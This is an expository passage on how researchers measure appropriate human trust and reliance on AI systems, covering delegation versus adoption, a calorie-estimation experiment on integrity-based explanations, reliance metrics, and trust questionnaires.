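Enjoyment has the opposite effect. Suppose a clerk enjoys checking invoices, and values that enjoyment at 4 points per invoice. If a correct check gains her 10 points and a wrong one loses her 10, she should delegate only to a system that is more than 20 percentage points more accurate than she is. If she correctly believes that the system is right 90% of the time and she is right 75% of the time, she will keep the task and count as under-trusting the system.

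People may also delegate to avoid responsibility. The payoff rule above assumes that a failure carries the same penalty whoever caused it, which is often false. Suppose a clerk gains 10 points for handling an invoice correctly and loses 10 for a mistake of her own, but loses only 6 if she can blame the system. If she is right 75% of the time, checking an invoice herself is worth 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. Delegating it to a system that is right 70% of the time is worth 7 − 1.8 = 5.2 points, so she delegates to a system she knows is less accurate, even if it saves her no effort. She might refuse to delegate even to a system more accurate than she is if her office blames people more for relying on a machine than for making an honest mistake.

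People may also refuse to delegate because they see themselves as competing with the machine. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. They expected people to be less willing to use automation the more they had invested in their own unaided performance. This might help explain why most of the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' soldier-spotting experiments chose to be scored on their own answers, even though they knew the program was more accurate.

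*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three kinds of error. People may not recognise that they can choose between automatic and manual control, they may misjudge how good each option is, or they may knowingly choose the option with the worse expected outcome. Only the second error involves a mistaken estimate, which may be an estimate of oneself, as with Ben. An observer can't tell the three errors apart from the choice alone. For example, a clerk may check handwritten invoices herself because she doesn't know that the system can read them, or because she thinks it reads them badly.

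Suppose a student would rather lose 50 cents than delegate a task to a program. That choice is an error if only the money counts, but it may be sensible if the satisfaction of doing the work counts too. Either way, it doesn't show that the student thinks the program is less accurate.

Some researchers see these difficulties as a reason to focus less on trust and more on behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, point out that people with different levels of trust can behave in similar ways, and that people do not always rate their own trust consistently. They also cite an experiment in which information about a system's performance raised users' reported trust, but their behaviour did not reflect the increase. They conclude that designers should try to calibrate users' behaviour, which they can observe, rather than a feeling they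 cannot measure directly.

This is reasonable as long as nothing changes. Ana already delegates, so a designer who looked only at behaviour would see no reason to intervene. But if practice raised her own accuracy from 75% to 80% and she noticed, she would stop delegating, because she still believes the system is right only 76% of the time. Her results would fall from 90% correct to 80%. With a more accurate estimate of the system's accuracy, she would keep delegating.

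### Before and after seeing the answer

In the cases so far, the user chooses before knowing what the system will do. Many AI systems, however, show a suggestion that the user can accept or reject. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of decision *delegation* and the second *adoption*, and studies both in a quiz tournament for teams of people and AI systems.

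On some questions, an AI teammate could answer as soon as it was ready, without anyone's approval. A wrong answer could lose the team five points and its chance to answer the question. The human players' only control was to mute the AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted was a form of delegation. In one game, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. On other questions, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and decided whether to adopt one.

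Even a muted AI still offered suggestions on this second type of question, so a team could sensibly mute an AI and still adopt its answers. An AI that knows a lot but answers too hastily is useful when somebody reviews its answers first, even though it is dangerous when it can act alone.

The difference matters most when answers are easy to check. Suppose a programmer writes working code for 75% of her tasks, while an AI system's code works for 60%. If she had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the system's code, she would keep every task and complete 75 out of 100. If she can run the code before deciding, she can adopt the 60 programs that work and write the other 40 herself. If those 40 are no harder for her than the rest, she would succeed on 30 of them, for a total of 90. She would then accept 60% of the system's suggestions even though she would never delegate to it, so her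 acceptance rate is a poor measure of her trust in it.

Adoption is better evidence of whether people can tell good answers from bad ones, but it also depends on the answer's wording and anything shown with it. The students who accepted persuasive answers from a model they knew was often wrong may have been convinced by the arguments without trusting the model in general. Someone who delegates in advance hasn't seen an argument, so her decision is better evidence of what she expects from the system, though it still reflects her self-confidence and other motives.

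The two decisions also depend on different facts about the system. Someone who delegates a whole set of tasks needs to know how often the system succeeds across the set. For someone who accepts only confident recommendations, the system's accuracy on the others doesn't matter, because she would do those tasks herself. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained systems to maximise the expected payoff of the person and the system together, rather than accuracy alone. On one artificial dataset, accuracy fell from about 86% to 69% while the expected payoff rose. The method was less successful on real data about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, where the payoff people would actually have received usually fell. The method also depends on users treating the system's stated confidence as accurate and always accepting or rejecting its recommendations accordingly.

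Researchers don't always distinguish the terms. Biswas and colleagues measured delegation in the strict sense, since their participants chose before seeing the AI's answer. But they also call it delegation when a programmer accepts a code suggestion after seeing it. The two cases are most alike when the user cannot judge the output. A tourist who asks an AI system to translate a message into a language she cannot read learns almost nothing from seeing the translation, so whether she sends it depends mainly on what she already thought of the system.

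## Classifying single decisions: the calorie-estimation study

A person's choice to use an AI system's answer does not show whether she thought the system was better than she was. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) therefore asked about the belief and the choice separately in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*. In their experiment, participants estimated the calories in food from pictures, with the help of an AI agent. For each dish, they could report that the agent was better at the task than they were, and then chose between its answer and their own.

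### Three facts and five categories

Three facts determine how the researchers classify a decision: who the person believes is better at the task, who is in fact better, and whom she chooses. Write T(h,a) for her trust in the agent, B_h(TW_h) for her belief about her own trustworthiness, and TW_h and TW_a for how trustworthy she and the agent are at the task. Her trust is appropriate if

T(h,a) > B_h(TW_h), TW_a ≥ TW_h, and she chooses the agent.

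She thinks the agent is better than she is, the agent is actually at least as good, and she chooses it. If the agent is actually worse (TW_a < TW_h), the same belief and choice count as over-trust.

Okamura and Yamada infer the belief from the choice, so their framework cannot represent someone choosing the party they think is worse. Mehrotra and colleagues allow for such choices, which they call inconsistent. In their examples, a driver who has no doubts about automatic gearboxes shifts gears by hand for pleasure, and someone who trusts herself more still hands over a decision to avoid responsibility for it. The researchers divide inconsistent choices by whether the person ended up with the better party.

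| Believes is better | Chooses | Agent is better | Person is better | Both are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | Appropriate | Over-trust | Appropriate |
| Herself | Herself | Under-trust | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Herself | Agent | Inconsistent, good outcome | Inconsistent, bad outcome | Inconsistent, good outcome |
| Agent | Herself | Inconsistent, bad outcome | Inconsistent, good outcome | Inconsistent, good outcome |

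The table follows the paper's eight equations. The paper's summary swaps two of the equation numbers, but the categories are the same. Mehrotra corrects the swap in the thesis.

To count as trusting appropriately, a person only has to rank herself and the agent correctly. The review by Mehrotra and colleagues has a stricter requirement, an exact match. Ana, the clerk who underrated her system but still delegated to it, would not meet that stricter requirement.

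### Fifteen dishes

The researchers recruited 182 people through the online platform Prolific and a university mailing list. They analysed the answers of 160, after excluding 19 who failed attention checks and three who seemed to have rushed through by making the same choice every time. The dishes came from around the world, because people can often judge their own cuisine well but rarely every cuisine.

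For each of 15 dishes, the participant first rated her confidence and picked one of four calorie figures. The agent then picked one of the same four, listed the ingredients it had recognised, and explained its answer. She could tick a box if she thought the agent could estimate the calories better than she could, and then chose between her answer and the agent's. Finally, she learned the correct figure and could adjust a "trust meter" that ran from 0 to 100.

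Participants gained 10 points for a correct final answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. The three highest scorers would qualify for a €15 voucher. The agent, which used a real food-recognition program, was right on 11 of the 15 dishes. Its four errors came in the same rounds for everyone (the 5th, 8th, 12th and 13th), although the order of the dishes varied.

Participants saw the agent's answer before choosing, so they were deciding whether to adopt a suggestion rather than delegating in the strict sense. A participant could think highly of the agent and still reject an estimate that looked absurd.

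For each dish, the researchers counted whoever came closer to the correct figure as better at the task. In their example, the options are 25, 66, 97 and 143 calories, and 97 is correct. If the participant picks 66 and the agent picks 143, she is 31 calories off and it is 46 off, so she is more trustworthy. If she then ticks the box and chooses the agent, she counts as over-trusting it, even though both answers are wrong and she would lose 10 points either way.

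The participants were in four groups of 40, which differed only in how the agent explained itself. The baseline explanation averaged 55 words and gave the source of the data, the estimated calories and the answer. The other three averaged between 125 and 130 words and appealed to some aspect of *integrity*, which is one of the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues think make a person trustworthy. For a picture of a curry, they went roughly as follows:

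- The *honesty* explanation stressed the importance of being honest, admitted that the agent had little training data on one item, and said it was moderately sure of its answer.
- The *transparency* explanation described how the agent had found a similar dish in its data, and showed pictures of how well the two matched.
- The *fairness* explanation warned of possible bias. The people who had labelled the ingredients of this Indian curry were all from Western countries, and none was a chef.

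### What the explanations changed

Each row below covers 600 decisions, 15 by each of 40 people.

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Inconsistent, good outcome | Inconsistent, bad outcome | Under-trust | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 32.7% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 28.5% | 6.8% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 30.2% | 6.8% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
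| Fairness | 55.2% | 21.8% | 6.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Only the fairness explanations clearly made appropriate trust more common. In a regression that allowed for differences between participants, their coefficient was 0.591, so the odds of appropriate trust were about 1.8 times as high as in the baseline group. Given the standard error of 0.162, the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.3 to 2.5. The type of explanation and the agent's errors together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in whether trust was appropriate, so they do little to predict any particular decision.

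The fairness group's advantage is much smaller when measured by how often people chose well. A choice is good if the chosen answer is at least as close as the other one, which is true of both appropriate trust and inconsistent choices with a good outcome. Adding the two gives 74.5% good choices in the baseline group, 71.8% with honesty, 71.2% with transparency and 77.0% with fairness. The fairness group had 13.4 percentage points more appropriate trust than the baseline group, but only 2.5 points more good choices. Most of the difference in appropriate trust came from how often people's choices agreed with what they had reported in the box.

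Mehrotra and colleagues note that the fairness explanations worked by increasing trust in the agent, which is surprising because they warned about bias. One participant reasoned that if the agent said its data were biased, this was presumably true, and that the agent was more trustworthy than the participant's own common sense. Another correctly rejected the agent's answer because it expressed doubts about a salad. The researchers suggest that these explanations made people think harder, but acknowledge that the fairness texts may have been more technical than the others. Length can't be the whole reason for the effect, since the honesty and transparency texts were about as long and didn't produce it.

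Honesty explanations raised stated trust the most. In the regression on trust-meter ratings, people who saw these explanations rated their trust about 8 points higher than the baseline group after the agent made an error, and about 3 points higher after it was right. The explanations therefore seem mainly to have softened the effect of errors. Across all groups, trust ratings fell by about 15 points when the agent made an error after a correct answer, and by about 35 when it made two errors in a row.

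A designer who looked only at the meter would therefore prefer honesty explanations, even though they barely changed appropriate trust. The meter can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because it ran from complete distrust to complete trust, not from 0% to 100% correct. A reading of 73 doesn't mean the participant expected the agent to be right on 73% of dishes, so we can't compare it with the agent's actual score of 11 out of 15.

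The agent's integrity did not affect the classification either. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that appropriate trust involves more than a correct belief about ability, but they scored the agent only on the accuracy of its answers. If its claims about who had labelled the data had been false, the percentages would have been the same.

### Inconsistent choices and the unticked box

The paper reports that about 30% of choices were inconsistent, but the figures in its table average 35% across all four groups, including 27.8% with fairness explanations and 40.5% in the baseline group.

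In interviews after the experiment, participants connected these choices with their scores. One thought the agent was better at identifying a dish but remembered that it had been wrong about a similar one, so they chose their own answer to avoid losing points. This person may have thought the agent was better in general but not on this dish, in which case the choice was sensible and the tick was misleading. Another was testing what would happen if they said they trusted the agent but did not choose its answer, and planned to do the same again if it worked. The experiment did not discourage this, because points depended only on the final choice, not on whether the tick was truthful.

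The voucher went only to the top three scorers, which gave people another reason to choose their own answers. Anyone who always chose the agent would score 70 points, with 11 correct answers and four wrong ones. To beat that score, a participant had to be right on some dish where the agent was wrong. She might therefore choose her own answer even when she thought the agent's was slightly more likely to be correct.

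These reasons explain why someone might tick the box and then choose herself. Leaving the box blank and then choosing the agent is easier to explain. The researchers took a blank box to mean that the participant thought she was better than the agent, but she might have thought they were equally good, had no opinion, or overlooked the box. The equations have no category for people who think the two are equal, so the researchers grouped them with people who thought themselves better.

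If such a participant then chose the agent, her choice counted as inconsistent, but it would usually have had a good outcome because the agent was right on 11 of the 15 dishes. This may partly explain why inconsistent choices with a good outcome were about four times as common as those with a bad one. It might also explain the effect of the fairness explanations, if those explanations prompted people who were going to choose the agent anyway to tick the box.

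### Identical answers and the score for guessing

Sometimes the participant and the agent picked the same figure. The researchers still asked her to choose between herself and the agent, based on the agent's reasoning and confidence, although the choice could not affect her points. Since both answers were equally close, any choice consistent with the box counted as appropriate trust, even when the shared answer was wrong. If a participant thought "we agree, so it doesn't matter" and left the box blank, her response counted as appropriate trust if she then chose herself and as inconsistent if she chose the agent.

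Other researchers disagree about how to treat such cases. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used an approach that counts keeping one's answer as appropriate reliance if the person and the AI are both right, and as over-reliance if both are wrong. The calorie study does not count the second case as over-reliance. Another ten used an approach that leaves out all cases where the two agree at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that in those cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or followed her own judgement. Guo and colleagues likewise define reliance only for cases where the person's and the AI's recommendations differ.

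Identical answers also raise the score that a participant would get by guessing. Suppose she tosses one coin to decide whether to tick the box and another to decide whom to choose. Her choice will agree with the box half the time. Let q be the share of dishes on which she and the agent give the same answer. On these, agreement between box and choice is enough for appropriate trust. On the rest, the box and the choice must also favour the closer answer, so only a quarter of her decisions will count. Her expected share of appropriate trust is

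q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/4 = (1 + q) / 4

If the answers were never the same, guessing would score 25%. If they were the same on half the dishes, it would score 37.5%.

We can get a plausible value of q for the experiment by assuming that participants were right on half the dishes, were no more likely to be right when the agent was right, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. They would then give the same correct answer as the agent on 37% of dishes and the same wrong answer on 4%, so q would be about 41% and guessing would score about 35%. The baseline group's 41.8% would be only about seven points better than guessing, and the fairness group's 55.2% about 20 points better.

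The share of good choices is even closer to chance. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would make a good choice on every dish where the answers were the same and on half of the others. That is (1 + q) / 2, or about 71%, and participants achieved 71% to 77%. The comparison depends on an assumed accuracy, and if participants were worse than that at estimating calories, their choices were further above chance. Without a benchmark of this kind, 77% looks like much better judgement than it may have been.

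### Judging a choice by one dish

Even a participant who judges probabilities perfectly will sometimes be classified as over-trusting the agent. Suppose she is right on half the dishes and the agent is right on 11 of 15. She knows this, so she ticks the box and chooses the agent every time. On average, her own estimate will be right on two of the four dishes that the agent gets wrong, and those two decisions will be classified as over-trust. That is 13% of her decisions, before counting dishes on which both are wrong but she is closer. By the same measure, participants in the experiment over-trusted the agent on only 5% to 9% of dishes.

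We could instead judge her decisions by long-run accuracy. The agent is right more often than she is, so she should believe it is better and choose it, regardless of which of them is right about a particular dish. The table compares the two methods for this participant and for others who estimate calories equally well but use the box or choose differently. The last row uses the same assumptions about errors as before.

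| What she does every time | Appropriate, judged dish by dish | Appropriate, judged by long-run accuracy | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks the box, chooses the agent | At least 73% | 100% | 70 |
| Leaves it blank, chooses herself | At least 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Leaves it blank, chooses the agent | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Tosses a coin for each | About 35% | 25% | 35 |

The participant who always chooses herself makes the worse choice every time and averages zero points. But she counts as trusting appropriately on at least half the dishes, more often than the baseline group did, because her answer is at least as close as the agent's whenever she is right. The participant who leaves the box blank and always chooses the agent earns as many points as the one who ticks it, but never counts as trusting appropriately.

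A high score doesn't show that someone can tell the agent's good answers from its bad ones either. A participant who always ticks the box and chooses the agent would score higher than any of the four groups, without looking at the dishes. Her accuracy would equal the agent's, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out for people who follow an AI system's every recommendation. People who follow it less often can do much better or worse. Someone who rejected the agent's answer on four of the 15 dishes could be right on all 15 or on only seven.

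Other researchers also judge trust by probabilities rather than single outcomes. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023), trust is appropriate if it matches the likelihood that the system will fulfil its contract, so one bad estimate of a curry would not make that trust inappropriate. Guo and colleagues judge reliance by expected payoff, and object that a yes-or-no verdict treats all mistakes alike. In the calorie task, choosing an agent that is right 73% of the time earns an average of 4.7 points per dish. By choosing herself instead, someone who is right 50% of the time loses all 4.7 points on average, while someone who is right 70% of the time loses only 0.7. Judged dish by dish, both could be labelled as under-trusting.

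But long-run accuracy is hard to measure in a short experiment. With 15 dishes, a person whose true accuracy is 50% will get five or fewer right, or ten or more, about 30% of the time. Her accuracy also depends on the dish. In the pilot study, an American participant often relied on the agent for a dish from Myanmar, and an Asian participant often did so for a Mexican one. If each estimated calories in her own cuisine more accurately than the agent, she should have relied on her own estimates for those dishes, and using a single accuracy figure for all 15 would wrongly classify this as under-trust. Researchers would need many dishes from each cuisine to measure accuracy separately for each.

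Judging each dish by its outcome avoids estimating these probabilities. This method is also fairer for comparing explanations than for measuring how good people's trust is. All four groups saw the agent make the same number of errors in the same rounds, so bad luck should have affected them about equally. The 13-point difference between the fairness and baseline groups is therefore more informative than the 55.2% itself, although most of that difference concerns the box.

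A later experiment by some of the same researchers used the calorie study's definition of appropriate trust as one of its measures, but set trustworthiness in advance instead of judging it by single outcomes. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2025), 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience chose where the police should patrol. An AI assistant made its own suggestion in each of eight rounds. The researchers set the trustworthiness of the participant and the assistant to high or low. The participant's level depended on how much experience she had in the area, according to her notes, and the assistant's on the data available about the location. In one round, the assistant's level was high and the participant's was low, but both recommended the wrong place. A participant who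 believed the assistant was better and chose it still counted as trusting it appropriately.

This separates a sensible choice from a lucky one, but the scenario assigned the levels without measuring anyone's ability. Telling a person that she has policed an area for years does not make her good at choosing where to patrol. The two parties also had equal levels in four of the eight rounds, and any consistent choice in those rounds counted as appropriate. If these four rounds replace identical answers in the formula above, someone who guessed throughout would show appropriate trust 37.5% of the time. Someone who always ticked the box and chose the assistant would do so in six of the eight rounds, or 75%.

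## Designing and scoring a study of appropriate trust

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether explanations help its doctors trust a diagnostic system appropriately. It shows explanations to half the doctors, asks all of them to rate their trust in the system, and finds that those who saw explanations give higher ratings. The higher trust could be appropriate or excessive, depending on how accurate the system is, and the doctors might not act on their ratings. According to Miller, most research on explanations has relied on studies of roughly this kind.

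The trust people report in a questionnaire is their *stated trust*, which many papers call perceived trust. They show *demonstrated trust* when they choose to rely on a system at some risk.

### What a study needs

Miller sets four requirements for testing whether an explanation, or any similar aid, improves trust. Participants must do a task with measurable results, because the point of trust is to help people predict what others will do, not simply to have more of it. Participants must also stand to lose something by trusting too much or too little, and they must know this. Trust means accepting vulnerability, so relying on a system when nothing is at stake doesn't require trust.

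Participants can show trust only if they are able to decline to use the system, since someone without that option hasn't accepted a risk. The fourth requirement, described earlier, is to vary the system's trustworthiness and check that trust rises and falls with it.

Real risk is hard to create in a laboratory, because participants can go home afterwards whatever happens. Researchers usually offer a bonus for good results. Losing a small bonus is far less serious than losing a patient, but Miller cites evidence that stakes of one dollar change how people play economic games online. Points can also motivate people. After one of Miller's experiments, some participants made a leaderboard, and people began asking to take part again without pay to climb it. Miller still warns against drawing conclusions about high-stakes decisions from such small risks.

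### The trust fall and its extensions

In a trust fall, a person closes her eyes and falls backwards for her friends to catch her. If she doesn't trust them, she won't fall. In 2016 David Miller and colleagues turned this into a test of trust in machines. Participants first watch or use a machine until they have some idea of how well it works. Then, for each problem, they choose whether to rely on the machine's answer or solve the problem themselves.

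The game shows whether people trust the machine, but not whether they should. Miller therefore describes two extensions that use agents of different quality.

In one study design, participants get to know two agents without being told which is better, and then choose one for each new task. If an explanation helps, people who saw it should pick the better agent more often, perhaps on eight tasks in ten instead of six. Self-confidence doesn't affect the choice, because participants can't do the task themselves. But the design tests only how people rank the agents. Someone who thinks the agents are right 30% and 20% of the time will pick the better agent every time, even if the true figures are 90% and 70%.

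In the other extension, each participant gets to know one agent, either a good one or a poor one, and then chooses between the agent and herself. The table shows invented results for two explanations, assuming that participants are less accurate than the good agent and more accurate than the poor one.

| What participants saw | Tasks delegated to the good agent | Tasks delegated to the poor agent |
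|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation A | 70% | 70% |
| Explanation B | 70% | 30% |

Explanation A makes people delegate more to any agent, while explanation B helps them recognise a poor one. A researcher who tested only the good agent would wrongly think the two explanations worked equally well.

Researchers can also combine the designs. In an experiment by Hussein and colleagues, each participant worked with a good agent and a poor one in turn, could always do the task alone, and filled in a trust questionnaire at intervals. With such data, researchers can estimate how much of the effect of an agent's quality on reliance occurs through changes in stated trust.

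In both extensions, participants choose without seeing the agent's answer, so they are delegating in the strict sense and have to rely on what they already think of the agent.

If the hospital's doctors will always see the system's diagnosis before they decide, researchers also need to show them the diagnosis in the study and score what they do with it.

### Several scores for the same decisions

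Most experiments show participants the AI's answer. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Researchers score the results in many ways.

Suppose three office workers, Dana, Eli and Fay, each check the same 20 emails for fraud with the help of an AI system. All three give the same first answers, which are right on 12 emails, while the system is right on 14. They agree with the system on ten emails, eight of them correctly, and keep those answers. On the ten where they disagree, the system is right on six and the workers on four. Dana and Eli each switch to the system's answer on five of these ten, while Fay switches on all of them.

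| | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the system is right (6 emails) | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Switches when the system is wrong (4 emails) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 14% | 21% | 0% |
| Emails right in the end | 15 | 13 | 14 |

The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the system's. The *switch rate* is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. *Over-reliance* is the share of the system's wrong answers that the person also gives as a final answer, and *under-reliance* is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

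Dana and Eli have the same agreement rate and switch rate, but Dana gets 15 emails right, more than she or the system would get alone. Eli gets 13 right, one fewer than if he had copied the system every time.

Over-reliance is a better guide, but it can also mislead. Dana's is 50% because she ended up with the system's answer on three of the six emails it got wrong, but on two of those three she had made the same mistake before seeing its answer. A colleague who started with the same answers as Dana and never switched would have an over-reliance of only 33%, although she would get just 12 emails right. Researchers therefore need to report under-reliance too, which would be 43% for the colleague. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

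Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that leave out cases where the person and the system agree from the start. As *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains, *relative AI reliance* is how often people correct a wrong first answer when the system is right. Dana's rate is 67%, Eli's is 50% and Fay's is 100%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep a right first answer when the system is wrong. Dana's rate is 75%, Eli's is 50% and Fay's is 0%.

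The names of these measures are confusing. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, but their formula counts only right answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides by the number of disagreements. With this formula, Dana's over-reliance would be 10% instead of 50%. Three approaches in their review also use different names for correcting a mistake because of the system's advice: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

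Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers another way to compare the workers. Here the "signal" is that the system is right. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells right advice from wrong advice, and *bias* is how reluctant she is to follow advice of either kind. Let H be the share of right advice she follows and F the share of wrong advice she follows, counting only the disagreements. Then

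sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 67% becomes 0.43 and 25% becomes −0.67. Dana follows 67% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice, so her sensitivity is 1.1 and her bias is 0.12, a slight reluctance to follow advice. Eli follows half of each, so both of his scores are zero, as expected from someone choosing at random. Fay has an extreme bias towards following the system. We can't calculate her sensitivity because she never rejects advice, so her choices give no evidence of whether she can tell good advice from bad.

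Ten disagreements are too few to establish that Dana has any skill. Someone who switched answers on five of the ten emails, chosen at random, would do at least as well as Dana 26% of the time.

### Two ways to lose points

Guo and colleagues also separate how much people rely on a system from how well they tell good advice from bad, but they measure errors in each by how much worse they make people's decisions. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the system's.

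Suppose that five of the ten disputed emails are long and five are short, and that the system is right about all the long ones but only one of the short ones. An ideal decision-maker who knew this would follow the system on the long emails and the workers on the short ones. She would get nine of the ten right, and 17 of the 20 overall. Someone who had to follow one party on every email would do best with the system, and would get 14 right. Combining the two can therefore gain at most three emails.

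Call the ideal score R and the score from always choosing the better party R₀. B is the person's actual score. R_m is the best score possible for someone who follows the system as often as this person does. Then

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / (R − R₀)

Dana and Eli follow the system on half the disputed emails, as the ideal decision-maker does. At that rate they could have scored 17, so neither has any reliance loss. Dana's discrimination loss is (17 − 15) / 3, or 0.67, and Eli's is (17 − 13) / 3, or 1.33. Fay always follows the system, which limits her score to 14, so her reliance loss is 1 and her discrimination loss is zero. That zero doesn't show that she can tell good advice from bad, because she never chooses which advice to accept.

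Fay's and Eli's scores differ by only one email, but they make different mistakes. Eli relies on the system as often as he should, but on the wrong emails, while Fay relies on it too much. Simply telling Fay to follow the system half as often would not help. If she chose at random which answers to reject, she would get 13 emails right on average, the same as Eli. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, reducing the loss from one kind of mistake will probably affect the loss from the other.

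Measuring in points also shows when the amount of reliance doesn't matter. If a person and a system are both guessing, how often the person follows the system makes no difference, even if that rate is far from a supposed ideal.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission test questions. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Participants did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions reduced it much more. Showing participants where the AI tended to fail could therefore have helped more than adjusting their general level of trust.

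In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

The hardest part of the method is working out what an ideal decision-maker could have known. In the email example, the pattern of long and short emails might be a coincidence, since there are only ten cases. Guo and colleagues treated the patterns in each dataset as real, which tends to make the ideal score too high. They then checked their conclusions with a more cautious calculation that grouped similar cases together.

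### What participants need to know

Comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker is unfair if they lacked the information to match it. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people use a model's predictions to decide whether to book flights. The study's researchers tell participants that the model is 80% accurate and show them its "confidence" in each prediction, without explaining exactly what this means. Participants who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

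This conclusion is premature because the participants don't know how often flights are late. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. Its warnings of a delay are right 80% of the time if half of all flights are late, but only about 31% of the time if one flight in ten is late. Participants who assume different delay rates will sensibly make different decisions, and the researchers can't tell whether a decision reflects the participant's assumed rate or an error of judgement.

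Hullman and colleagues suggest telling participants how common delays are, or stating the probability that each prediction is right. Researchers should also pay participants by the same rule used to judge their decisions. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can simulate how an ideal participant would do, which would have revealed the problem with the hotel reviews.

A well-specified study can also look for the reason behind a bad decision. A participant might start with a wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, revise her beliefs too little, or choose an action that doesn't fit her beliefs. Researchers can never entirely rule out that she misunderstood the instructions.

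### Stated and demonstrated trust

Researchers most often measure stated trust in AI with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It contains 12 statements, seven about trust and five about distrust. Many researchers reverse the answers about distrust and average all 12 into one trust score.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice with 1,485 people, who each watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly. A single score fitted their answers poorly. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found one of about −0.95, which would make them almost exact opposites. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted much better, though they still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the two separately,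 but acknowledge that they may appear separate simply because people respond differently to negatively worded statements.

The questionnaire distinguished good systems from bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the chatbot was 4.6 when it answered simple questions correctly and 2.0 when it gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown. But like the trust meter in the calorie study, the questionnaire can't show whether people trust a system too much or too little. If researchers instead ask people to predict how many of the next 20 answers will be right, they can compare the prediction with the actual number.

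Scharowski and colleagues did not test whether the questionnaire predicts behaviour. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to a different trust questionnaire with people's behaviour. The study recruited 300 people, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the grades and backgrounds of 15 students, along with an AI prediction for each, and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. The predictions were right for 11 of the 15 students, or 73%. Participants learned only at the end how many of their own answers were right.

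Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with the agreement rate, and also with the switch rate among people who answered before seeing the prediction. It therefore explained only about 6% of the variation in each. Spillner and colleagues conclude that stated trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure both. They point out that people can agree with an AI because they reason as it does, without trusting it.

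The weak correlation may also be partly due to chance. Participants' agreement rates had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If all of them had been equally likely to agree with each prediction, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11.4 points over 15 decisions. That figure would be lower if some predictions were easier to agree with than others. Even so, 15 decisions give only a rough estimate of how much a person tends to rely on the AI, so the true correlation with stated trust is probably stronger than 0.25.

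The experiment also doesn't meet two of Miller's requirements. The AI was equally accurate for all participants, and they had nothing real to lose because they received the same £3 however well they did.

Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. After five practice mushrooms, participants could classify each of 20 more themselves or delegate it to an AI, whose answer they couldn't see. A right answer earned 15 points, while a wrong one lost 10 points for some participants and 25 for others. The points affected their pay.

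Participants delegated only 35% of the mushrooms. They misclassified 45% of the ones they kept, while the AI misclassified 20% of the ones it received. Each mushroom they kept therefore lost them about 6 points on average with the small penalty, and about 10 with the large one. Yet by the end, most participants said they tended to trust the AI. After adjusting for experimental group, the amount people had delegated explained only about 1% of the variation in their final trust ratings.

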